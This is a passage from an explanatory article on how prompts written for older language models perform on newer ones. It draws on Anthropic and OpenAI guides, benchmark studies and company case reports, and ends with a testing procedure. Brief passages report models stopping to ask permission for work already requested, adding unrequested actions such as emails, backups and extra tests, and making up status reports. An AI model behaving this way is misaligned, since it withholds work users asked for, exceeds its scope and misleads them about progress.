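Wu's own example was an instruction to verify every change to a web page, which makes sense for a redesign but wastes time when the user only wants to correct a word. The team replaced the instruction with an explanation of why testing the server alone doesn't show what users will experience, and asked Claude to run the application after larger changes. Wu then criticized the replacement too, because it doesn't define a large change.

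The total guidance available to Claude fell by less than 80%, because the team moved some of the instructions elsewhere. Guidance on code review and verification went into skills that Claude loads when it needs them, and instructions for using tools went into the tools' descriptions.

"No measurable loss" also depends on how precise the measurements were, and Anthropic gives no figures. If the team ran each prompt once on 500 separate tasks, and Claude solved about 80% with both, chance could produce a difference of up to about five points either way. A real loss of two or three points could go unnoticed. Coding tests may also miss things that annoy users. Wu said people dislike it when Claude tells them to go to sleep, or stops after two of a job's five parts to ask whether to continue. The team is building tests for such behavior, but Wu told Willison the team wasn't completely confident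 that a change to the prompt was an improvement.

The shorter prompt is only for Anthropic's most advanced models. Older ones keep the full version, so developers who use a cheap model for easy jobs can't assume that a prompt trimmed for an expensive model will also work on the cheap one.

### Changes in both directions

Newer models need fewer instructions in some respects, but their behavior doesn't always change in the same direction. Opus 4.6 readily started subagents, extra copies of a model that each take part of a job, and Opus 4.8 started fewer. Opus 5 starts them more readily again, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*. A user who corrected for either earlier version would therefore have had the wrong correction for the next. For Opus 5, Anthropic suggests telling the model not to use subagents for small tasks.

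The length of responses has also changed unpredictably. Anthropic describes its latest models as generally less wordy, but Opus 5 writes longer replies and documents than earlier Opus models did. Lowering its effort setting reduces its thinking but doesn't reliably shorten its output, so users who want short answers have to ask for them.

Fable 5.1 gives fewer progress updates than Fable 5 and may go quiet for minutes at a time during long tasks. Sometimes the application is the cause. The part of the response that holds the model's short notes between steps is empty by default, and if the application doesn't request them, users may blame the model for the missing updates. The cause can also be a line in the prompt that someone wrote to quiet a more talkative model.

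The table gives some of the instructions that Anthropic now tells users to remove or reconsider:

| Old instruction | Why people added it | What can happen with a newer version |
|---|---|---|
| "Hold all findings for the final response" | Some earlier models gave frequent updates | Fable 5.1 says even less during long tasks |
| "After every 3 tool calls, summarize progress" | To force regular updates | Opus 4.8 gives good updates without it |
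| Avoid bullet points and bold text | Earlier models overused them | Fable 5.1 leaves out structure that readers need |
| "Include a final verification step" | To catch mistakes | Opus 5 checks its work more than necessary |
| "Answer directly without deliberating" | To save time and money | Fable 5.2 still thinks at medium effort and above |

The first two instructions are opposites, and both are out of date for some model.

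The formatting rule is especially easy to keep by mistake, because Anthropic still offers a long version of it as a sample prompt in its general guide. In a note underneath, Anthropic tells users of Fable 5.1 to remove the rule or replace it with a shorter one. Someone who copied the prompt into an application a year ago has probably not seen the note. Fable 5.1 might then compare six phones by price, weight and battery life in paragraphs when the reader needs a table.

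### Whether examples still help

Anthropic's general guide calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of Claude's answers. But in the July post, Shihipar wrote that examples of how to use a tool limit the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. Willison, who often recommends examples, told the two Anthropic employees that this "kind of breaks my prompting model a little bit". It had surprised Shihipar as well.

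The two pieces of advice are mostly compatible. An example narrows what a model does, which helps when the user already knows what the result should look like. A company that wants every product description in the same style can show Claude three good ones. An example does harm when the model could find a better approach than the one shown. For tools, Shihipar recommends making the options clear instead of giving examples. A to-do list that only allows the states "pending", "in_progress" and "completed" suggests how to use it.

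Anthropic's recent advice fits this division, because it uses examples to guide the form of the answer. To stop Fable 5.1 from copying passages without quotation marks, the company recommends adding one complete example of a correct answer, with a sentence explaining why it is correct. For Opus 5, it recommends examples of the progress updates the user wants.

Anthropic's own chat applications provide an example of narrowing. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer prompt added long rules about copyright and an example in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In the example, Claude declines to draw Sonic, a video game character, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison typed in the same request and got the same offer. Because he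 used the example's exact words, this doesn't show that axolotls will appear in response to other requests, though he wondered whether they might.

The new copyright rules also show that a better model doesn't always get a shorter prompt. Willison suspects that Anthropic added them because two music publishers had just sued the company over song lyrics. A model with better judgment about code doesn't need a rule about comments, but that judgment doesn't resolve a company's legal position, and the model still has to be told what the company has decided.

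This only partly reconciles the advice about examples. Shihipar also told Willison, without limiting the point to tools, that removing examples had been "extremely helpful" because Claude was more creative than the examples. According to the general guide, examples improve accuracy as well as consistency. The developers Liang and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about examples, and nothing in the guides is a reason for either side to stop testing.

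### How OpenAI's advice has changed

OpenAI's advice has also changed from model to model. When the company introduced its first reasoning models in 2024, it advised users to keep prompts simple and not to ask for step-by-step thinking, since those models already reasoned before answering. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, did not reason before answering, and OpenAI's guide to it still recommended asking for a plan or for step-by-step reasoning. So whether to include the instruction depended on the kind of model, and a newer model could need it when an older one didn't.

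The GPT-4.1 guide also described the model as more literal than its predecessors. It advised users to leave out all-caps text, bribes and tips at first, because the model might give them too much weight. Later that year, Anthropic gave a similar warning about emphasis for Opus 4.5.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* told startups that moving to the model also meant "mastering how to optimize it". OpenAI's GPT-5 prompting guide described how Cursor, which makes a code editor, had told models to gather information thoroughly. Older models needed that encouragement, but it led GPT-5 to search repeatedly on small tasks, so Cursor softened the wording. OpenAI also warned that contradictory instructions could harm GPT-5's performance more than that of other models, because GPT-5 puts effort into trying to reconcile them.

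OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against carrying over every instruction from older prompts. Older prompts often specify the process in too much detail because earlier models needed help staying on track, and that detail can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. OpenAI describes the model as literal and thorough, and recommends telling it what counts as success and when to stop. The model is also brief by default, so developers whose application needs a warm tone have to ask for it.

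The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that role definitions, such as telling a model that it is a tax adviser, are back at the top of OpenAI's recommended prompt structure after people had dismissed them as outdated. The article also describes OpenAI's method for moving to GPT-5.5, which is to start with the smallest prompt that does the job and add to it only after testing on representative examples.

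Willison quotes figures that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced total tokens by 41–66%. This is a stronger claim than Anthropic's, since Anthropic reports only that there was no loss. But the quoted passage doesn't explain how OpenAI chose the sample, or whether the improvement is relative or in percentage points. A 10% improvement on a score of 60% could mean 66% or 70%.

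OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide to the current GPT-6 series, refers developers to a separate set of prompting advice for GPT-6 Astra. According to Tabbit's *GPT-6 Astra prompt guide*, an index of such material, the advice covers how much initiative the model should take, which instructions have priority, when to use subagents and how much to test. Most of this advice is about managing an agent, and few users of Claude 2.1 would have needed it.

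In late 2025, Google likewise recommended short, direct prompts for Gemini 3 and warned that the model might overanalyze elaborate prompting techniques used with earlier models. Agreement between three competitors makes it more likely that the change is real, though they could have copied one another's advice. Independent tests of old prompts are better evidence, and their results are more mixed.

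OpenAI and Anthropic now offer to make these changes automatically. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can apply the GPT-5.6 recommendations to a developer's project, and Claude Code has a command that trims a user's instruction files. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* suggests asking Fable 5 to read those files and quote any rules that contradict each other. This saves work, but users who let a model rewrite their prompts may get better results without learning what changed.

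### Instructions as evidence of what people want

Models that follow instructions literally seem to need precise instructions, while advice to rely on a model's judgment seems to call for fewer. OpenAI addressed how instructions and judgment relate in October 2026, when it reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company said that models should serve what people value, within firm limits and under human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what that is. OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

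If instructions are evidence of what a developer wants, outdated instructions are misleading. A developer's prompt may insist in capitals on using a search tool only because an older model rarely used it. A new model has no access to this history, so it might reasonably infer that searching matters more to the developer than speed or cost. A model that gives more weight to its users' wishes could be misled more badly.

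Giving a reason makes an instruction clearer. One example, in Anthropic's guide since at least October 2025, concerns an application that reads Claude's answers aloud. The better prompt doesn't just tell Claude never to use ellipses, but also explains that the speech software can't pronounce them. Claude can then infer that it should probably avoid other unpronounceable symbols too. A developer who later reads the prompt can also see that the line can be deleted once the software can handle ellipses.

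The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so it isn't evidence of how well GPT-6 infers what people mean. Models that infer intent still need context. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5*, Shihipar writes that Fable is the first model with which the quality of the work is limited by his ability to clarify what he hasn't yet decided or discovered. This is close to what Subramonyam and colleagues called the intentionality gap. A stronger model can carry out more of a plan, but it also has to guess at more of the decisions the user hasn't made.

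### Effort, pauses and checking

Much of the newer advice is about settings and supervision. Anthropic's current models have an effort setting, from low to max, that controls how much work the model puts into a request. (This is separate from the user's own effort, which Jahani and colleagues included in their formula.) The level names don't mean the same thing from one model to the next. At medium, Fable 5.1 does about as well as Fable 5 and costs less. Anthropic recommends starting at high for Fable 5.1, while OpenAI suggests trying low and medium first for GPT-5.5.

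The default level also differs between the models, with Claude Opus 5.5 using medium and Fable 5.2 using high. A developer who switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 without specifying a level gets both a stronger model and a higher setting. No error appears, so the developer may attribute the better results, longer waits and higher bills to the model alone.

Users also have to decide when an agent should stop and ask. For Fable 5, Anthropic suggests telling it to pause only before something destructive or irreversible, when the scope of the work really changes, or when it needs information that only the user has. Fable 5.1 sometimes stops too early, either announcing its next step instead of taking it or asking permission for work the user has already requested. Anthropic's fix begins by telling the model that the user is not watching and can't answer questions. This sentence accounts for much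 of the fix's effect, but Anthropic warns that the instruction may also make the model less likely to ask about an ambiguous request.

More capable agents still need limits. Fable 5 occasionally drafts an email that nobody asked for or makes backup copies of a project. Anthropic recommends telling the model to report what it finds, without attempting a repair, when a user is only describing a problem. Fable 5.1 may fix nearby code or add more tests than a change needs. Anthropic reports that an explicit instruction substantially reduced this extra work without measurably changing the model's success rate.

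Advice on verification differs even between models of the same generation. For long tasks, Anthropic recommends asking Fable 5 to check its work at regular intervals, using separate subagents that haven't seen the earlier reasoning. It also suggests having the model compare each claim of progress with an actual result, which nearly eliminated made-up status reports in the company's tests. For Opus 5, Anthropic advises removing instructions to verify, because the model checks its work anyway and extra checking adds time and expense. The difference may partly be because the recommendation for regular checks concerns very long runs. Still, a user who learned from one of these models how "Claude 5" should check its work would be wrong about the other.

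The table groups the guidance into what newer models need less of, what they still need, and what has become important with agents. The exceptions come from the companies' own guides.

| Status | Guidance | Current advice | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less needed | Detailed steps | Describe the result and let the model choose how to reach it | Number the steps when their order matters |
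| Less needed | Repetition | State an instruction once, where it applies | For Opus 5, a reminder to be concise can help at the end of a long prompt |
| Less needed | Emphasis | Use plain wording without capitals | Anthropic's own sample prompts still contain "NEVER" and "DO NOT" |
| Still needed | Purpose | Explain why the instruction matters and who will use the result | A reason can go out of date too |
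| Still needed | Context | Supply facts and preferences that the model can't find for itself | Leave out what it can see in the files |
| Still needed | Limits on action | Define the scope and which actions need approval | Overly cautious limits can stop useful work |
| New | Effort settings | Test several levels on each new version | The same name can mean a different amount of thinking |
| New | When to pause | Say which decisions belong to the user | Fewer pauses may mean fewer useful questions |
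| New | How to verify | Have long-running agents check claims against results | Opus 5 already checks its own work |

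## Tests of old prompts on newer models

Anyone with access to several models can check the developers' advice by running the same prompt on each, as Jahani and colleagues did with old DALL-E prompts. Most published tests on text tasks used models that developers have since replaced, so their exact figures are out of date. They still show how large the effect of a prompt usually is and how easily a small test can mislead.

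### Politeness and formatting

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, the first in a Wharton School series, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested how much small changes in wording matter. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions and asked each question 100 times with each of four prompts. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

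On average, the difference between asking and ordering was close to zero. The number of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in all 100 attempts was the same with either wording. Yet on one question its success rate was 61 percentage points higher with one wording, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other. These effects cancel out in the average. Together, the ten largest differences in each direction would move the average over 198 questions by only 0.4 points.

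Differences of that size are too large to be luck over 100 attempts, so the wording probably mattered for those questions. But nobody could have predicted which questions would benefit from politeness. A user who compares two wordings on a single question may see a real effect and wrongly conclude that it applies to other questions.

The instruction about the form of the answer mattered more, at least by the strictest standard, which counted a question only if the model got it right every time. By that standard, leaving the instruction out lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points and GPT-4o mini's by 12.1. When 51 right answers out of 100 were enough, leaving it out raised one model's score and lowered the other's by about 1.5 points, and these differences could have been due to chance. The instruction seems to have made the answers more consistent without helping the models solve more questions.

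Later reports in the series tested threats, tips and expert roles and again found little general benefit. These results are evidence against the folk theory that threats make a model try harder, though a threat may still change the answer to a particular question.

### Asking a model to reason when it already does

An instruction to think step by step can only help in cases where the model would otherwise have answered without reasoning. Let g be the share of cases in which it reasons unprompted, and b the number of points that reasoning adds to its accuracy. If the model always obeys the instruction, the gain is

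(1 − g) · b

Suppose reasoning raises a model's score on some task by 24 points, about as much as the instruction to reason added for GPT-4 on the prime number test. The instruction would then add 22.8 points for a model that reasons unprompted 5% of the time, and 1.2 points for one that does so 95% of the time.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested three prompts on successive OpenAI models, using school mathematics problems. The first prompt contained only the problem, the second also asked the model to think step by step, and the third asked for steps and imposed rules, such as using no outside common sense.

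| Model and number of problems | Problem only | Step by step | Steps and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

Khan concludes that the rules help a middling model and hurt a better one. The evidence that they help is weak, because with GPT-4o the two longer prompts gave different results on only four problems. If the prompts were equally good, all four would still favor the same one one time in eight. The GPT-5 result rests on far more problems. Since the third prompt also asked for steps, its other rules apparently canceled the benefit of asking for them. In one of Khan's examples, GPT-5 had to take 25% off a $40 shirt and then another 10%. It stopped at $30, without taking off the other 10%, because the rules limited it to the numbers given.

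The study should still be read with caution, because Khan ran each problem only once per prompt and some of the worked examples are wrong. In one, Khan marks GPT-4o wrong for continuing the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 with 17, which is correct because the gaps between the numbers grow by one each time. The paper also dates its GPT-5 version to October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

### The same techniques on older and newer models

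*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared three pairs of older and newer models on 195 Python programming tasks, running every prompt three times. The table gives the average number of tasks solved with a plain request, with two examples added, and with an instruction to explain the answer step by step.

| Model | Plain request | Two examples | Step by step |
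|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | 75.0 | 74.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | 88.7 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

Examples helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, but they helped the newer Mistral and Qwen models at least as much as the older ones. Asking for steps helped only Mistral 7B. Rudyk and colleagues suggest that newer GPT models already have what prompting techniques used to add. Their figures don't quite fit this, because a prompt that combined steps with right and wrong examples raised GPT-4o's total to 90.3, a larger gain than it gave GPT-3.5. The two Mistral models also differ greatly in size, so moving from one to the other isn't much like an ordinary upgrade.

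The study partly repeats earlier work by Khojah and colleagues, who had also tested an expert role. Telling the model to act as a software developer who follows best practices had no statistically significant effect on whether the code worked. On the same 195 tasks, with the same three kinds of prompt, GPT-4o's success rate was on average 6.5 percentage points lower than Khojah and colleagues had found. This difference between two teams' tests of nominally the same model was larger than the effect of most of the prompts.

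Newer models can also respond in opposite ways to the same technique. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six programs that search for better prompts, starting from a one-sentence prompt asking for the best move. One program only added solved puzzles as examples. This raised the share of puzzles that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved from 26.3% to 32.4%, but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%. None of the six programs improved Luna's average. With the original prompt, Luna wrote about 1,500 tokens per move, most of them presumably reasoning, while Flash Lite wrote 14. Perhaps the examples, which showed answers, interfered with Luna's own method.

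### How much of a prompt's benefit carries over

A test of an old prompt on a new model can compare the results with those of the same prompt on the old model, a plain prompt on the new model, or the best prompt anyone can find for the new model. The old prompt may do well in the first two comparisons and still get worse results than the best prompt would.

*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) provides data for the second and third comparisons. The researchers turned four models' written reasoning into advisory prompts, then gave each model its own advice and the other models' advice. The table shows the average gain in percentage points.

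| Task | Model's own prompt | Another model's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a program's error | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Solve programming problems | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Work out a program's input | 3.5 | −0.7 |
| Predict a program's output | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| All tests | 3.5 | 1.3 |

On average, a little over a third of the benefit carried over, though the share varied widely by task. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports a similar result for prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3. They usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but less than they helped DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse than the starting prompt.

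In the chess study, Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt found for each of seven models and ran it unchanged on the other models. Of the 49 combinations, 31 did better than the one-sentence prompt, 16 did worse and two did the same. How well a prompt works on one model is a poor guide to how well it will work on others. The prompt that had helped its own model most, Flash Lite's, harmed five of the seven others. The prompt found for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest players, improved all seven. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, higher than the average result of any search run on DeepSeek itself.

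Many individual answers can change even when average accuracy barely does. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested models with system prompts tuned for other models, asking whether one statement followed from another. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on average, but about one answer in ten changed. A user who had learned which answers to trust would notice the changed answers more than the drop in accuracy.

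Researchers disagree about whether the same prompts work best on different models. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which agreement between models' rankings of prompts was only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *S2LPP*, Cheng, Li and colleagues found that the prompts that worked best were consistent across models of different sizes, and they use small models to choose prompts for large ones. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes instructions developed on Gemini 2.5 Flash that raised the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a bracket-matching task from 72.5% to 80%. Prompts may transfer better between related models, but the Gemini result covers only one task and one model family.

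### A prompt that survived, and one that needed repairs

Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how their company, Verint, replaced Claude 3 Haiku, which was about to be withdrawn. Verint used the model in a service that answers questions for call-center staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. With essentially the same prompt, most of the candidate replacements answered more questions correctly than the old model. On Verint's own questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 12.8 percentage points higher than Claude 3 Haiku and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 4.9 points higher, while the small Nova Micro scored 9.3 points lower.

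Casey and colleagues then tried to improve the prompt for Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with two automatic tools, but found no version that was clearly better. Putting key instructions in capitals seemed to help slightly, contrary to much current advice, but the result was too uncertain to rely on. One automatically tuned prompt raised the score by 8 points on the company's questions but did not raise it on a public set. It also made the model say "I don't know" more than three times as often.

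*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of old prompts at Tursio, whose search application turns plain questions into database queries. The prompts passed all of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. For instance, when someone asked for a trend "over time", GPT-4.1 didn't sort the results by date, because the prompts didn't include an instruction to sort. The team wrote longer prompts with explicit rules, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test.

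Both perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because Tursio had adjusted the old prompts until they passed on the old model and the new prompts until they passed on the new one. The 2% loss is more informative, but it may overstate the loss on fresh questions, since the old model had the advantage of prompts fitted to the test.

The two companies' experiences differ partly because people read Verint's answers, whereas software has to run Tursio's. Verint also had trouble with format. It rejected two OpenAI models that couldn't keep to the required structure, and Qwen3-32B did so only after Verint added formatted examples. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports the same pattern on 128,000 labeled cases. Instructions about meaning carried over reliably, but those about output format had to be adapted to each model.

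That study is also the best evidence for automatic rewriting. Its method produced prompts that matched those written by experts and cut the manual work by 97%. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) describes an earlier method that rewrites a prompt using the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Automatic rewriting can therefore recover performance lost when switching models, but Verint's attempts and the chess results show that it often finds nothing better than the prompt it was given.

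### Upsun's code-review agent

Upsun, a cloud-hosting company, tried the opposite of Tursio's repair after reading that Anthropic had cut most of Claude Code's system prompt. Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code* (October 2026) describes how the company removed about 80% of its code-review agent's prompt and all four of the agent's subagents, each of which had looked for a different kind of fault. According to Upsun, review quality stayed the same, the cost per review fell by more than half, and reviews arrived about 25% sooner.

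Upsun ran its main tests on Claude Opus 5 before and after the cut, so a better model can't explain the savings. For the same reason, the tests don't show whether an older model needed the deleted instructions. Upsun removed the instructions and the subagents at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change saved. Removing the subagents probably saved more, since all four had read the same files and reasoned about them separately.

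Upsun judged quality with an evaluation set, a fixed batch of 25 test cases written by hand and scored the same way every time. The short prompt at first failed some cases that the long one had passed. After investigating, the team decided that five of these failures were false alarms. The long prompt had passed those cases only because it contained a phrase that happened to match them.

The prompt had gradually come to fit the cases without anyone planning it. Over several months, whenever the agent failed a case, someone had asked a model for a fix, and the fix had looked general enough to accept. Many developers who tune a prompt against a fixed set of cases will have the same problem without knowing it, and it makes any shorter prompt look worse than it is. Similarly, in the chess study, prompts that helped models solve more puzzles did not clearly improve their moves in actual games.

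Upsun may well have been right to remove the five cases, but doing so creates a new bias. If a team examines only the cases that the new prompt fails and removes the unfair ones, the new prompt's score can only go up. A fairer check would also look for cases that unfairly favor the new prompt, or use new cases written before either prompt had run. Upsun's report covers one company's experience with one agent and gives no scores.

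### What 25 cases can detect

Suppose two prompts each succeed on about 80% of tasks, and we compare them on n cases with one run each. Treating the two sets of results as independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference is roughly

1.96 · √(2 · 0.8 · 0.2 / n)

The table gives this margin and the chance that a random set of cases contains no example of a fault that affects 2% or 5% of tasks.

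| Cases | Margin of error | Misses a 2% fault | Misses a 5% fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±22 points | 60% | 28% |
| 100 | ±11 points | 13% | 0.6% |
| 400 | ±6 points | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

With 25 cases, then, a prompt could be 15 points worse without the test showing it. Comparing the prompts case by case is more precise, because cases that both pass or both fail drop out. Even so, the new prompt would have to fail six cases that the old one passed, and pass none that the old one failed, before chance became an unlikely explanation. (Six coin flips all land the same way about 3% of the time, and five do so about 6% of the time.)

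As with negative flips, random variation between runs makes this harder. At a 90% pass rate, two runs of the same prompt will give different results on an average of 4.5 of the 25 cases. Running each case several times reduces this noise, but the test still covers only 25 kinds of situation.

Hand-picked test cases are better than random ones at catching faults that the person choosing them already has in mind, but not at catching faults that nobody has thought of. Upsun made its cases very different from each other, so its set probably covers more than 25 random reviews would. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests at least 100 examples as a practical minimum for an early application, and more where mistakes would be serious.

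### How to test an old prompt on a new model

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Save real inputs and good outputs while the old model is still available. Tursio had a year's notice before OpenAI shut down GPT-4-32k, but only three months for GPT-4.5-preview.
2. Check the answers that will serve as the standard. When DoorDash, the delivery company, built a test set for code review, it found that its engineers' judgments were frequently wrong, and settled disagreements by going back to the evidence.
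3. Put some of the cases aside, and don't use them while changing the prompt.
4. Run the old model with the old prompt, the new model with the old prompt, and the new model with a minimal prompt. Run each several times.
5. If the minimal prompt falls short, restore the old instructions one at a time, and keep those that help in repeated runs.
6. Try the finished prompt on the cases put aside.

The three combinations in step 4 separate effects that users easily confuse. Repeated runs of the old model show how much results vary when nothing has changed. Comparing the two models on the old prompt shows the effect of the upgrade alone, and comparing the two prompts on the new model shows whether the old instructions still help.

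A minimal prompt has to be worked out for the model that will use it. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes cutting the examples in prompts to the minimum that each of six models needed. The prompt cut down for Qwen-2.5-32b worked on none of the other five.

In step 5, it makes sense to begin with the output format and with facts the model can't find out for itself, since format caused trouble at both Tursio and Verint. Each restored instruction needs a test on every kind of task the application handles. When Commey added general rules to the prompt of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the number of cases it answered properly from the supplied documents fell from 26 out of 30 to 9, but stricter instructions about output improved another task, extracting data in a fixed format.

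Testing many instructions also produces false successes. If 20 useless instructions each have a 5% chance of appearing to help, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, and useless instructions start to accumulate in the prompt again. The cases set aside in step 3 help guard against this. Restoring one instruction at a time can also miss two that only work together. So if the minimal prompt still does worse after all the instructions have been tested, it may be better to start from the old prompt and remove instructions instead.

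These tests can be inexpensive. Running Upsun's 25 cases once cost about $7 with the shorter prompt, so running 100 similar cases five times would cost about $140. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends repeating such tests automatically whenever the model, the prompt or the main collection of documents changes.

If a test set contains only the old model's good outputs, the old model passes every case by definition, so a new model can only match it or do worse, even if it is much better at other tasks. To find out what the new model has made possible, a team also needs to test it on tasks that the old model failed, including those that users stopped giving it.
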